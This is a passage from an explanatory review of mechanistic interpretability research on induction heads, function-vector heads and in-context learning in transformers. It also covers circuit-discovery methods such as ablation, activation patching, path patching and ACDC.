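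The researchers then held parts of the computation at their correct values throughout training, which they call clamping, and watched how the network learned the rest.

| Clamped | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token step | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 |
| Copying | Previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 |
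| Previous-token step and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| Previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth |

Here the previous-token step means both attending to the previous token and writing its content into the residual stream. Clamping the attention alone left the curve almost unchanged. The results suggest that the abruptness comes from the interdependence of the previous-token step, matching and copying. Earlier work had focused on the first two and often assumed that copying was easy to learn.

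The same division explains why some changes to the data delayed the phase change. More kinds of character made matching harder to learn, and more labels made copying harder to learn. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary could also delay induction heads in language models, but they didn't test this.

Several heads in the second layer learned induction, although one was enough. When the researchers allowed only one second-layer head to operate during training, the network still learned the task whichever head they chose, but more slowly, so the extra heads seem to speed up learning. The connections between heads were also redundant, with three previous-token heads each supplying information to several induction heads.

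Which attention heads learn the task depends partly on the random starting weights. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) study this dependence mathematically in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, for a broad class of tasks that includes induction. They prove that if an attention-only transformer starts on a certain low-dimensional surface in the space of its weights, training keeps it there. Learning can then be described by a few coordinates, each representing a simple operation such as looking one position back. In their simplified setup, small changes in the starting weights can change which of the competing circuits the model learns. Their experiments suggest that a network starting elsewhere moves towards the surface, but they did not prove this.

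### Partial solutions and training data

Before Singh and colleagues' experiments, Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, had studied a similar task in which the network could also succeed by memorising labels. Each sequence contained eight items with their labels, followed by an item to classify. Four properties of the data made the network more likely to use the context:

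- a larger number of classes
- more variation within each class
- more items from the same class in one sequence
- a skewed distribution, with a few common classes and many rare ones

The first three also reduced memorisation, but the right amount of skew led the network to memorise the common classes and use the context for the rare ones. Natural language has a similar distribution of common and rare words. Stephanie Chan and colleagues had found the same effects in a 12-layer transformer in 2022.

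Reddy's explanation of the abrupt change uses a simplified loss with three learned quantities. The first, $p$, controls attention to the previous token, $m$ controls matching, and $c$ is how well the final classifier reads labels. With $N$ labels in the sequence and $L$ possible labels,

$$\text{loss} = \log\!\left(1+(N-1)e^{-z}+(L-N)e^{-z'}\right),$$

$$z=\frac{e^y-1}{e^y+2N}\,c, \qquad z'=\frac{e^y}{e^y+2N}\,c, \qquad y=m\,\frac{e^p}{e^p+N}.$$

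All three quantities start at zero, where only $c$ has a gradient, because $m$ has no effect while $c$ is zero and $p$ has no effect while $m$ is zero. As $c$ grows, the network learns to rule out labels that are not in the sequence. With 32 possible labels and eight in the sequence, this can lower the loss from $\log 32 \approx 3.5$ to about $\log 8 \approx 2.1$. The larger $c$ also increases the gradients of $m$ and $p$, which then grow quickly.

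If every possible label appears in the sequence, $L = N$ and even $c$ has no gradient at the start of training. In Reddy's experiments with such data, four of six runs settled on a poor solution. Guessing among the labels in the sequence therefore seems to help the network learn induction.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, found a partial solution that seems to have the opposite effect. They trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of each token depends only on the token before it. Every sequence came from a new chain, so the network had to estimate the probabilities from the context. If token $i$ has occurred $n_i$ times with a successor, and $j$ was that successor $n_{ij}$ times, the best estimate with $k$ possible tokens is

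$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij}+1}{n_i+k}.$$

For example, with two possible tokens, if B has followed A in three of four cases, the estimate for B is $4/6$, or about 0.67. A suitable head attends to all the tokens that came right after earlier occurrences of the current token and averages them, instead of copying one.

The networks first gave every token equal probability, then predicted tokens by how often they had occurred in the sequence, and only after a long plateau began to use the preceding token. One-layer networks never reached this last stage. When Edelman and colleagues trained networks on chains where overall frequencies gave no useful information, the networks learned the full solution faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

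This result probably differs from Reddy's because the two partial solutions train different things. Guessing among the labels in the sequence trains a classifier that the induction head will need. Counting tokens doesn't require a previous-token head, and in Edelman and colleagues' simplified model it initially pushes the first layer towards attending to the current token. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning (2025)* found that longer contexts delay induction heads.

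### Why in-context learning can fade

In some synthetic tasks, in-context learning appears and later disappears. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, using handwritten characters whose labels stayed the same throughout training. Each sequence contained two labelled characters, one from the same class as the character to classify, so the network could either copy the matching label from the sequence or rely on what it had memorised.

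To find out which it did, the researchers swapped the two labels in test sequences. Early in training, the network usually gave the swapped label, as an induction head would. By the end it gave the label from training, but it did little better than chance when that label was missing from the sequence, so it wasn't relying on memory alone. It had learned to find the character's usual label in the sequence, regardless of which character the label now followed.

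The second-layer heads stayed nearly the same during this change. They kept attending to a label and copying it, while the first-layer heads switched their attention from the previous token to their own position. When Singh and colleagues put the final second-layer weights into earlier snapshots of the network, it behaved much as it had before, except in the initial plateau.

The shared second layer also helps explain why in-context learning appears. Networks trained on data that required in-context learning had a long plateau, but they learned quickly when the researchers gave them second-layer weights from a network that had already switched to the later strategy. The two strategies help each other in the second layer and compete in the first, which the paper calls "coopetition". In-context learning doesn't appear if the later strategy has already fully formed.

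A toy loss reproduces the rise and fall:

$$\left(\lVert a^*b^*c^*-abc\rVert^2+\mu\right)\lVert d^*b^*c^*-dbc\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert ad\rVert^2 .$$

The letters are vectors, stars mark their correct values, and the products are tensor products. Both strategies use the second-layer parts $b$ and $c$. In the first layer, $a$ is the previous-token step and $d$ is the alternative to it. The last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$. In-context learning comes first because $d$ has more entries and takes longer to learn. But when $\mu$ is positive, only the later strategy can bring the loss to zero, and $a$ eventually shrinks back to zero.

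With $\mu = 0$, the faster strategy remains dominant permanently. Singh and colleagues looked for a change in the data that would have this effect. Normally, the match in the sequence was a different drawing of the same character. When they used the identical image instead, in-context learning persisted, including in 12-layer transformers.

It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. Reddy saw no fading in a smaller network, and Olsson and colleagues' measure stayed constant to the end of training. Ordinary text also contains new names and phrases that a model can't have memorised, so induction remains more useful there than in a task with fixed labels.

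### Formation on ordinary text

The heads that do induction can change during training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined snapshots of three language models with about a billion active parameters each. At least three strong induction heads were present by about 6 billion training tokens in Pythia 1B, 20 billion in OLMoE and 23 billion in OLMo 1B. The first OLMoE snapshot is at 20 billion tokens, so its heads may have formed earlier.

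In each model, of all the heads that passed Xu's test either when heads first began to pass or at the end, only about a third passed both times. OLMo 1B gained heads and lost none, but the two strongest early heads in OLMoE almost completely stopped attending to the induction target. Some heads that lost this attention pattern still mattered to the circuit because they had begun to detect repeated tokens, so a head's later contribution can be missed if only its attention score is measured.

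In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) altered the training text of four Pythia models with between 14 and 160 million parameters. They used gradients to estimate how much each training sample helped particular heads form. Samples with high estimates were often repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML or meaningless strings. Removing up to a tenth of the samples, chosen for their high estimates, delayed induction heads, and repeating those samples made the heads form earlier. Removing or repeating random samples had little effect. The models eventually reached similar induction scores in either case, so the high-estimate samples mainly affected how quickly the heads formed.

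In-context learning rose and fell with the induction heads in these experiments, which Chen and colleagues regard as direct causal evidence of a link. This evidence is stronger than the original coincidence in timing, and it comes from natural text. But changing the training data affects the whole model, so repetitive samples could also improve in-context learning through other components. Chen and colleagues also traced influential samples in OLMo 2 models with one and seven billion parameters, but retraining them would have taken too much compute. For models of that size and larger, the evidence that forming induction heads improves in-context learning is still mostly correlational.

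## How much in-context learning induction heads explain

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they defined as the fall in loss as the context grows, in transformers of any size. They suggested that the circuits responsible in large models use the same mechanism as two-layer induction heads, or a similar one, and can also match tokens that are similar but not identical. They called their evidence preliminary and indirect, and graded it as follows.

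| Claim | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute the majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The small models have 1 to 6 layers. The large ones range from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

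In large models, the best evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is that the two appear together in the phase change early in training. Over 75% of the final in-context learning forms in that window, but Olsson and colleagues call it naive to conclude that induction heads are responsible for that share. They rate the smeared-key experiment as weak evidence about large models, and they treat the heads that match on meaning as showing only that the claim is plausible. Finally, they argue by analogy that, since all their measurements look much the same in small and large models, the simplest explanation is that the mechanism is the same too.

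The alternative they find most compelling is that other composing heads form at the same time as induction heads. A large model has many more heads than a two-layer one, so it has room for other uses of Q- and K-composition. Above some size, these other heads could together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do. Timing can't rule this out, because the phase change may be the point at which a model learns to compose layers at all. In two-layer attention-only models, the only other candidates are simple copying heads, and one-layer models also have those but learn little from context. The argument by elimination is therefore convincing for small models, but it depends on those models having little room for other mechanisms.

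### Removing heads one at a time

The causal evidence comes from ablation. Olsson and colleagues ran a trained model on 10,000 examples with a single head removed and measured how much the difference between the losses at tokens 500 and 50 changed. They did this for the heads of their small models at many points in training, for a total of more than 50,000 ablations. In the attention-only models, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

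Ablating most of the other heads increased in-context learning by this measure. Olsson and colleagues explain that a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or the context. If an ablation damages the general knowledge, the context makes more of a difference, so the gap in loss between early and late tokens grows, and the model's score can improve even though its predictions get worse.

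Ablation is easiest to interpret in attention-only models, where everything the model learns from context must come through the heads. In a model with MLP layers, removing a head can also disrupt neurons that had adapted to its typical output, which makes an unimportant head look important. An MLP layer may also normally use two heads but work with only one, so that removing either has little effect. In one of the small models with MLP layers, removing one induction head had the opposite effect from removing the others. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the primary mechanism in small attention-only models, and regarded the ablations as only suggestive for models with MLP layers.

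"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations for its full-scale models. A larger model has more heads to remove, and each run takes more compute, so the paper estimates that the compute needed to ablate every head grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.33. A model with a thousand times as many parameters would therefore need about ten thousand times as much compute.

The effect of ablating an induction head can vary considerably between small models with MLP layers. In a later study, *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) ablated the strongest induction head in each of eight public models, measured the effect on copying in synthetic sequences, and compared it with the effect of ablating 24 random heads in the same model. Removing the induction head had a significant effect in OPT-125M (9.57 standard deviations above the average for random heads), Pythia-160M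 (4.25) and Pythia-410M (2.07). The effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. All three significant results have a p-value of 1/25, or 0.04, which is the smallest possible with only 24 random heads.

The weak results in GPT-2 may mean only that no single induction head is essential, even for copying, the task that defines these heads. Removing one head leaves the model's other induction heads in place, and later components may also compensate for the loss.

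Saldaña Ulloa also ablated the MLP layer at the same depth as the induction head and found a comparable or larger effect. In Pythia-70M, ablating the MLP layer changed the copying score by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for the head. Removing a whole layer disrupts much else, so this doesn't show that the MLP layer does the copying. But these ablations can't establish that attention matters more than the MLP layers either, and Saldaña Ulloa claims only that induction circuits play a causal part.

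### Why the score hardly depends on model size

The gap of about 0.4 nats is nearly the same in small and large models, and this similarity does not depend on the two positions chosen. Olsson and colleagues also compared the loss at the last token of the context, number 8,192, with the loss at various earlier positions, and still found only small differences between models. For some earlier positions, small models did slightly more in-context learning than large ones.

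A large model can predict text much better than a small one and still have the same score, because the score is the difference between the loss at token 50 and the loss at token 500. Suppose a small model's loss falls from 3.4 to 3.0 between those positions, while a large model's falls from 2.4 to 2.0. Both losses fall by 0.4, so the scores are equal. In the real models, the large model's lead in the first ten tokens may come from having more stored knowledge about the world, which would let it identify the kind of text from fewer tokens. The score leaves out this early progress, although it is also learning from context.

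Olsson and colleagues suggest that the remaining 0.4 nats may be harder for a large model to gain because it has already made the easy predictions. They still find it strange that the model's greater ability so closely offsets the greater difficulty.

The constant score supports the analogy between small and large models because it doesn't change with size. But few-shot learning does. Large models can use a handful of examples to learn tasks that small models can't learn at all, so a measure that gives both the same score is not measuring that ability. To find out whether induction heads explain few-shot learning, researchers had to ablate them and test the models on few-shot tasks.

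### Ablating induction heads on few-shot tasks

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, which are larger than most of the models Olsson and colleagues trained. They ranked the heads by prefix matching on repeated random tokens and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages over other text. In Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, 1% is about ten heads. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads in the same layers.

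Some tasks used letter patterns. For example, the model had to label sequences such as "X H X H" as "Foo" and random sequences as "Bar". In other tasks, it had to label word pairs by category, with a fruit and an animal as "Foo" and a piece of furniture and a profession as "Bar". No example pair from the right category shared a word with the question, so the model could not find the answer just by matching a repeated word. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3-8B after ten examples, where guessing would give 50%.

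| Task | Full model | Top 1% ablated | Random 1% ablated | Top 3% ablated | Random 3% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition of letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Centre-embedding (such as "G L O L G") | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |

The effects on InternLM2-20B were similar but mostly smaller. For example, ablating the top 1% of heads reduced its accuracy on the repetition task from 88.1% to 73.4%.

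Crosbie and Shutova also tested ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. In Llama-3-8B, ablating the top 1% of heads reduced this benefit by 63.8% on a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On film reviews the benefit fell by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without. On hate speech detection, however, ablating the induction heads had no more effect than ablating random ones.

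Crosbie and Shutova also tried leaving the heads in place but stopping them from attending to tokens that had followed a token like the current one. When they did this to the top 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B, accuracy on letter repetition fell from 91.3% to 65.3%, nearly as far as when they removed the heads. This suggests that the heads help by attending in the way induction requires. But the block also prevents the final colon from attending to the labels in the examples, since each label follows a colon. It would therefore affect any head that gets information about the task from those labels, whether or not the head copies them. Crosbie and Shutova note that their experiments can't show whether induction heads are the only mechanism involved.

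### Function-vector heads

A function vector is a vector inside the model that represents a task. Two groups, led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel, independently discovered such vectors. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo". An induction head that copies tokens can't produce this answer because it does not appear in the prompt. But if some heads use the examples to write a vector for the task of naming capitals into the residual stream, later layers can use that vector to turn "Egypt" into "Cairo".

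Researchers find these heads by an intervention. They average a head's output over many correct prompts for a task, which gives $\bar a$. Then they shuffle the answers in the examples, so that Greece might be paired with Beijing, and the prompt no longer identifies the task. Finally, they replace the head's output on the shuffled prompt with $\bar a$ and measure the change in the probability of the right answer $y$:

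$$\text{score} = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, head output} = \bar a) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt}).$$

A head with a high score carries information about the task that the shuffled examples no longer provide. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) gave models shuffled prompts and added function vectors to the residual stream a third of the way up the network. This restored most of the accuracy seen with correct examples in most of their models, though not in Pythia-2.8B.

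Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads by each score. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the others the overlap was between 5% and 15%. However, the scores are related: in most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked in the same range by function-vector score.

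This correlation complicates earlier ablations, including those of Crosbie and Shutova, because removing the heads with the highest induction scores also removes some that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa, on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Ablating induction heads without this control reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads. With the control, in models above a billion parameters, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. The difference grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

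The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads because of how heads are scored. A head gets a high function-vector score by improving answers on few-shot tasks, and a high induction score by attending to the right place in random text, so it is unsurprising that the first score better predicts which heads matter on few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by using separate sets of tasks to score the heads and to test the ablations. The scoring also can't explain why removing the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy so little. At least in these models and on these tasks, heads that only do induction contribute little to few-shot accuracy.

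Induction heads may still matter earlier in training. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, but function-vector heads appeared only around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise with the induction heads and kept rising. Many of the function-vector heads had high induction scores at first and then lost them, while no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the more effective function-vector mechanism. They suggested testing this by interfering with induction heads during training. They also considered whether function-vector heads might combine induction with another mechanism, but function-vector heads with low induction scores also mattered.

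### Training models not to copy

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text, with the same settings and starting weights. For one model, they left out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted. For example, if "public static" occurs twice in a text, the second "static" doesn't count toward the loss. This removed 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss, although the model could still use them as context.

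The method penalises copying as well as removing the reward for it. The loss includes a token only if that token never followed the preceding token earlier in the text, so an induction head's prediction is always wrong on the tokens that count. The model trained this way developed only one head with a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Six of its ten best prefix-matching heads lowered the probability of the token an induction head would copy.

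By the end of training, the model trained not to copy was 66% less accurate at repeating random tokens than the ordinary model. To check whether this was only because so many tokens had been removed from the loss, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model with the same number removed at random. After 5,000 steps, the third model repeated random tokens with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the model trained not to copy.

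The researchers then gave the models five examples of each of 34 tasks they call abstractive, in which the model should produce an answer instead of finding it in the question. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples. The researchers therefore tested the models again without the right answer in the examples. They also tested extractive tasks, in which the answer is one of the words in the question.

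| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Trained not to copy |
|---|---|---|
| 34 abstractive tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| The same, right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1 | 22.1 |
| Present to past tense | 55.3 | 78.2 |
| Sentiment | 64.6 | 17.4 |
| Sentiment, right answer kept out of the examples | 2.7 | 36.8 |
| Choosing the first of three words | 94.9 | 19.1 |

On average, the model trained not to copy did about as well on abstractive tasks as the ordinary model and learned them at about the same point in training. It did worse on nearly all the extractive tasks where the two differed significantly. A second pair of models, each with 2.8 billion parameters, gave similar results.

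The experiment shows that few-shot learning of abstractive tasks can develop with much weaker induction heads and without the phase change. The higher average of 22.1% does not show that suppressing copying makes a model better at learning tasks, because a model that has learned to avoid repetition has an advantage when the right answer is never a repetition. In the sentiment task, for example, keeping the right label out of the examples leaves five examples that all have the wrong label, and the ordinary model nearly always failed.

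Function-vector heads also formed in the model trained not to copy, and they still mattered for its few-shot accuracy. This is evidence against the idea that these heads need strong induction heads as a first stage. Some prefix matching remained, though, so a weak form of induction could have helped.

Şahin and colleagues tried a stricter version that also left out near-repetitions, such as "National" with and without a space before it. This removed 52.5% of the tokens from the loss. Average accuracy on abstractive tasks fell to 10.9%, or 12.8% with the right answer kept out of the examples. They point out that leaving out so many tokens may also have removed useful training unrelated to copying, so it is hard to say how much of the decline comes from weaker induction. Accuracy is also low in all the models, and larger models or harder tasks could behave differently.

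These results help reconcile Crosbie and Shutova's findings with those of Yin and Steinhardt. In all of Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the model chooses from a few labels, so a prompt with ten balanced examples already contains the right one. The sentiment results suggest that an ordinary model relies heavily on labels it has just seen. Induction heads could therefore matter a lot for choosing between "Foo" and "Bar" but much less for naming the capital of Egypt.

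### Which kind of in-context learning the hypothesis fits

The hypothesis still fits the fall in loss over a long text much better than it fits few-shot learning in general. Şahin and colleagues remeasured the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500, using only texts in which copying could predict neither token. The ordinary model no longer showed a sudden improvement during training, and the two models scored about the same. The sudden improvement that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore seems to come mostly from copying. This supports their account of the phase change, but it also means the score is weak evidence about how models learn tasks that don't involve copying.

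Ablations in trained models also support this. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on synthetic sequences whose patterns they could learn only from the context. Ablating all induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance and severely impaired a model with 3 billion, while ablating the same number of other heads made little difference. Yin and Steinhardt found that in models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affected the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500 more than ablating function-vector heads did. This gap narrowed as models grew, and in their smallest models, ablating either kind had no more effect than ablating random heads. For few-shot accuracy, ablating function-vector heads had the larger effect.

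Even in this sense, it remains unproven that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning in large models. Comparing two kinds of head shows which matters more, but not what share of the total either contributes. The answer also depends on what counts as an induction head. Feucht and colleagues argue that concept heads, which copy whole words by meaning, may be more broadly relevant to in-context learning than heads that copy tokens. Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis allows for looser matching of this kind, but most of the ablations target heads chosen by how they treat repeated random tokens, and so could miss heads that match only on meaning.

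## Finding a circuit by intervention, by hand and automatically

The ablations described so far removed heads that researchers had already picked out, usually by how they behave on repeated text. For a new behaviour, researchers don't know in advance which heads to pick, so they have to intervene on every component, or every connection between components, and see which interventions change the model's answer. The result depends on what they replace a component with, what they measure and which paths through the network they leave open.

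### What to put in a component's place

The simplest intervention, zero ablation, sets a component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues object that zero is arbitrary, because later components may rely on a head's average output as if it were a constant. In an invented example, a head writes 6 in some direction when a name is repeated and 4 when it isn't, and a later head responds to whether the value is above or below 5. The neutral value is 5. Zero is far below the values the later head normally receives, so it acts as an exaggerated signal that no name is repeated. Wang and colleagues also found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

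Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes whatever varies within the set and keeps whatever is constant. Every sentence in the Mary-and-John task repeats a name, so averaging over those sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". They averaged separately for each sentence template because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

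An average can still be a value the component never produces, like the 5 in the invented case. Resample ablation, also called an interchange intervention, replaces the component's output with its output on one other prompt. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer this method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They cite an argument by Lawrence Chan and colleagues that zeros and averages both take a model too far from activations it could really have.

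### Activation patching

Resample ablation is most informative when the two prompts differ in only one respect. Activation patching uses such a pair, and Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and save its activations.
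2. Run it on an altered prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is "John".
3. Run the altered prompt again, but replace one head's output with the output saved from the clean run.

If the prediction moves from "John" towards "Mary", the head carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. With LD for the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", the usual score is

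$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{altered}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{altered}}} .$$

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. Testing all 144 heads in GPT-2 small takes 144 patched runs per pair of prompts, plus the two initial runs without patching.

Researchers also patch in the other direction, putting altered activations into the clean run. Restoring a clean activation tests whether one head's information is enough to bring the answer back, while inserting an altered one tests whether the model needs that head. The two tests can disagree when two heads carry the same information. Restoring either may bring the answer back, but corrupting just one may not change the answer because the other still works. Zhang and Nanda studied only restoration.

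### Path patching

Patching a head changes the input of every later component that reads its output. The measured effect is therefore a total over all routes to the logits. Wang and colleagues designed path patching to separate the routes. It needs a sending head and a receiver, which can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream. Their altered prompts replace the names with three random ones. The procedure has four forward passes:

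1. Run the altered prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt and save the activations.
3. Run the original prompt with the sender's output taken from pass 1 and every other head's output fixed at its value from pass 2. Recompute the MLP layers and layer normalisation, and save the input that the receiver would get.
4. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the saved one. Recompute everything after the receiver and measure the logit difference.

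Because pass 3 fixes the other heads, the swapped value can reach the receiver only along the residual stream and through MLP layers. A "direct" effect here therefore means one that passes through no other attention head. Pass 4 restores the sender's original output, so its other routes are unaffected.

An invented example with two heads illustrates this separation. On the original prompt, an early head adds 0.5 directly to the logit difference and writes a mark that a later head's query reads. The later head gives "Mary" 0.8 of its attention with the mark and 0.2 without it, and adds three times this attention weight to the logit difference. On the altered prompt, the early head adds nothing and writes no mark.

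| Intervention on the early head | Its direct contribution | Later head's contribution | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 | |
| Activation patching | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Path patching to the logits | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Path patching to the later head's query | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Activation patching shows that the early head matters but not how. Path patching shows that most of its effect comes from directing the later head's attention. The two drops add up to 2.3 here because the contributions are additive, but in a real network, MLP layers and layer normalisation can make the sum inexact.

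Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first used the final residual stream as the receiver to find the heads that directly affect the logits. They then used the queries of those heads as receivers to find what controls their attention, and continued in this way towards the input. This led to the 26-head circuit. They averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later extended path patching to any number of paths.

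### How the measure and the altered prompt change the result

A logit difference of 2.9 means that the model gives "Mary" about 18 times ($e^{2.9}$) the probability of "John". Zhang and Nanda recommend this measure because it cancels effects unrelated to the choice between the two names. For example, a head that raises the logits of all names equally increases the probability of "Mary" but leaves the logit difference unchanged.

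Probability also can't fall below zero, which makes it harder to detect heads that lower the logit of the right name. GPT-2 small has two such heads. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the average probability of the original answer was only 0.03, so patching could lower it by at most 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a fall of about 0.027. One of the two heads scored −0.022 and went undetected. With three random names in the altered prompt, the probability before patching was only 0.0005, and they detected neither head. Using the logit difference, they detected both heads in both cases.

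A third option is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole output distribution $P$ of the clean run with the distribution $Q$ after an intervention:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)} .$$

It doesn't require the researcher to specify a right and a wrong answer, but it also counts changes unrelated to the names.

The altered prompt affects the result at least as much. One common method adds random noise to the embeddings of the important tokens instead of replacing the tokens. In GPT-2 small, three heads that copy the right name to the output gave it 0.58 of their attention on average on clean prompts. With noise, they gave it 0.26 and the other name 0.21. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism, since the model wasn't trained on such inputs. When they looked for the MLP layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger version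 of the model, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. With replaced tokens, the peak was two to five times lower.

Patching results also depend on which tokens the researcher replaces. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", patching detected only one of the three copying heads. When they changed the first "John" and the first "Mary" to random names, nearly every variant of the method found all three. Changing the second "John" affects only which name is repeated, so patching traces that information, while using random names changes the names themselves, so patching shows where the model processes them. All the heads detected by changing the second "John" belonged to Wang and colleagues' circuit, but many of that circuit's heads were missing. Zhang and Nanda concluded that finding the rest had required both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

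### Pruning edges automatically

Conmy and colleagues describe a workflow that most earlier circuit studies share. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure, then decide what counts as a component, and finally run patching experiments until they have removed every connection that doesn't matter. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), automates the last step. Researchers still have to work out what each remaining component does.

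ACDC starts with the full graph $G$ and visits the components in order from output to input. For each edge into a component, it replaces the value that the edge carries with the value from an altered prompt. If $H$ is the current graph and $H'$ is the graph without the edge, the algorithm deletes the edge for good when

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\Vert\,H') - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\Vert\,H) < \tau .$$

The researcher sets the threshold $\tau$, and a higher $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit. Each decision to keep or delete an edge depends on the earlier deletions. If two edges carry the same information, deleting the first has no effect, but the second then becomes essential, so the order of testing determines which one stays in the circuit. Conmy and colleagues saw the order affect their results in one case.

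Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on behaviours whose circuits earlier researchers had found by hand. In one, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and all 68 were in the hand-found circuit. For the Mary-and-John task, they used a coarser graph that didn't separate queries, keys and values. In eight minutes on one graphics processor, ACDC found nine heads that were enough to do the task, all of them among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Runs that kept over a tenth of the edges sometimes took hours.

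These successes depended on the settings. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well ACDC separated edges in the hand-found circuit from other edges over a range of thresholds. Perfect separation scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. In the docstring task, a small four-layer model completes Python documentation.

| Task | KL divergence, values from altered prompts | Task's own measure, values from altered prompts | KL divergence, zeros |
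|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |
| Number above 17 | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 |

The task-specific measure for the Mary and John example is the logit difference. Conmy and colleagues warn that a search can push such a measure too high by finding a subgraph that does the task more strongly than the full model. Some of their subgraphs had logit differences over 15, compared with about 4 for the full model.

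In two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it used zeros as replacement values, but did poorly when it used values from altered prompts. These are the only cases in the study where the true circuit is certain, because a compiler put it there. They differ from trained language models, in which later components can come to depend on an earlier component's average output.

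ACDC also tends to miss heads that work against the right answer. In the Mary-and-John task it found them only at a very low threshold, where it kept 443 edges, including some from heads outside the hand-found circuit. ACDC could have included those extra heads by mistake, or the original researchers could have missed them. The AUC can't show which, because it measures agreement with circuits that their discoverers acknowledged had gaps.

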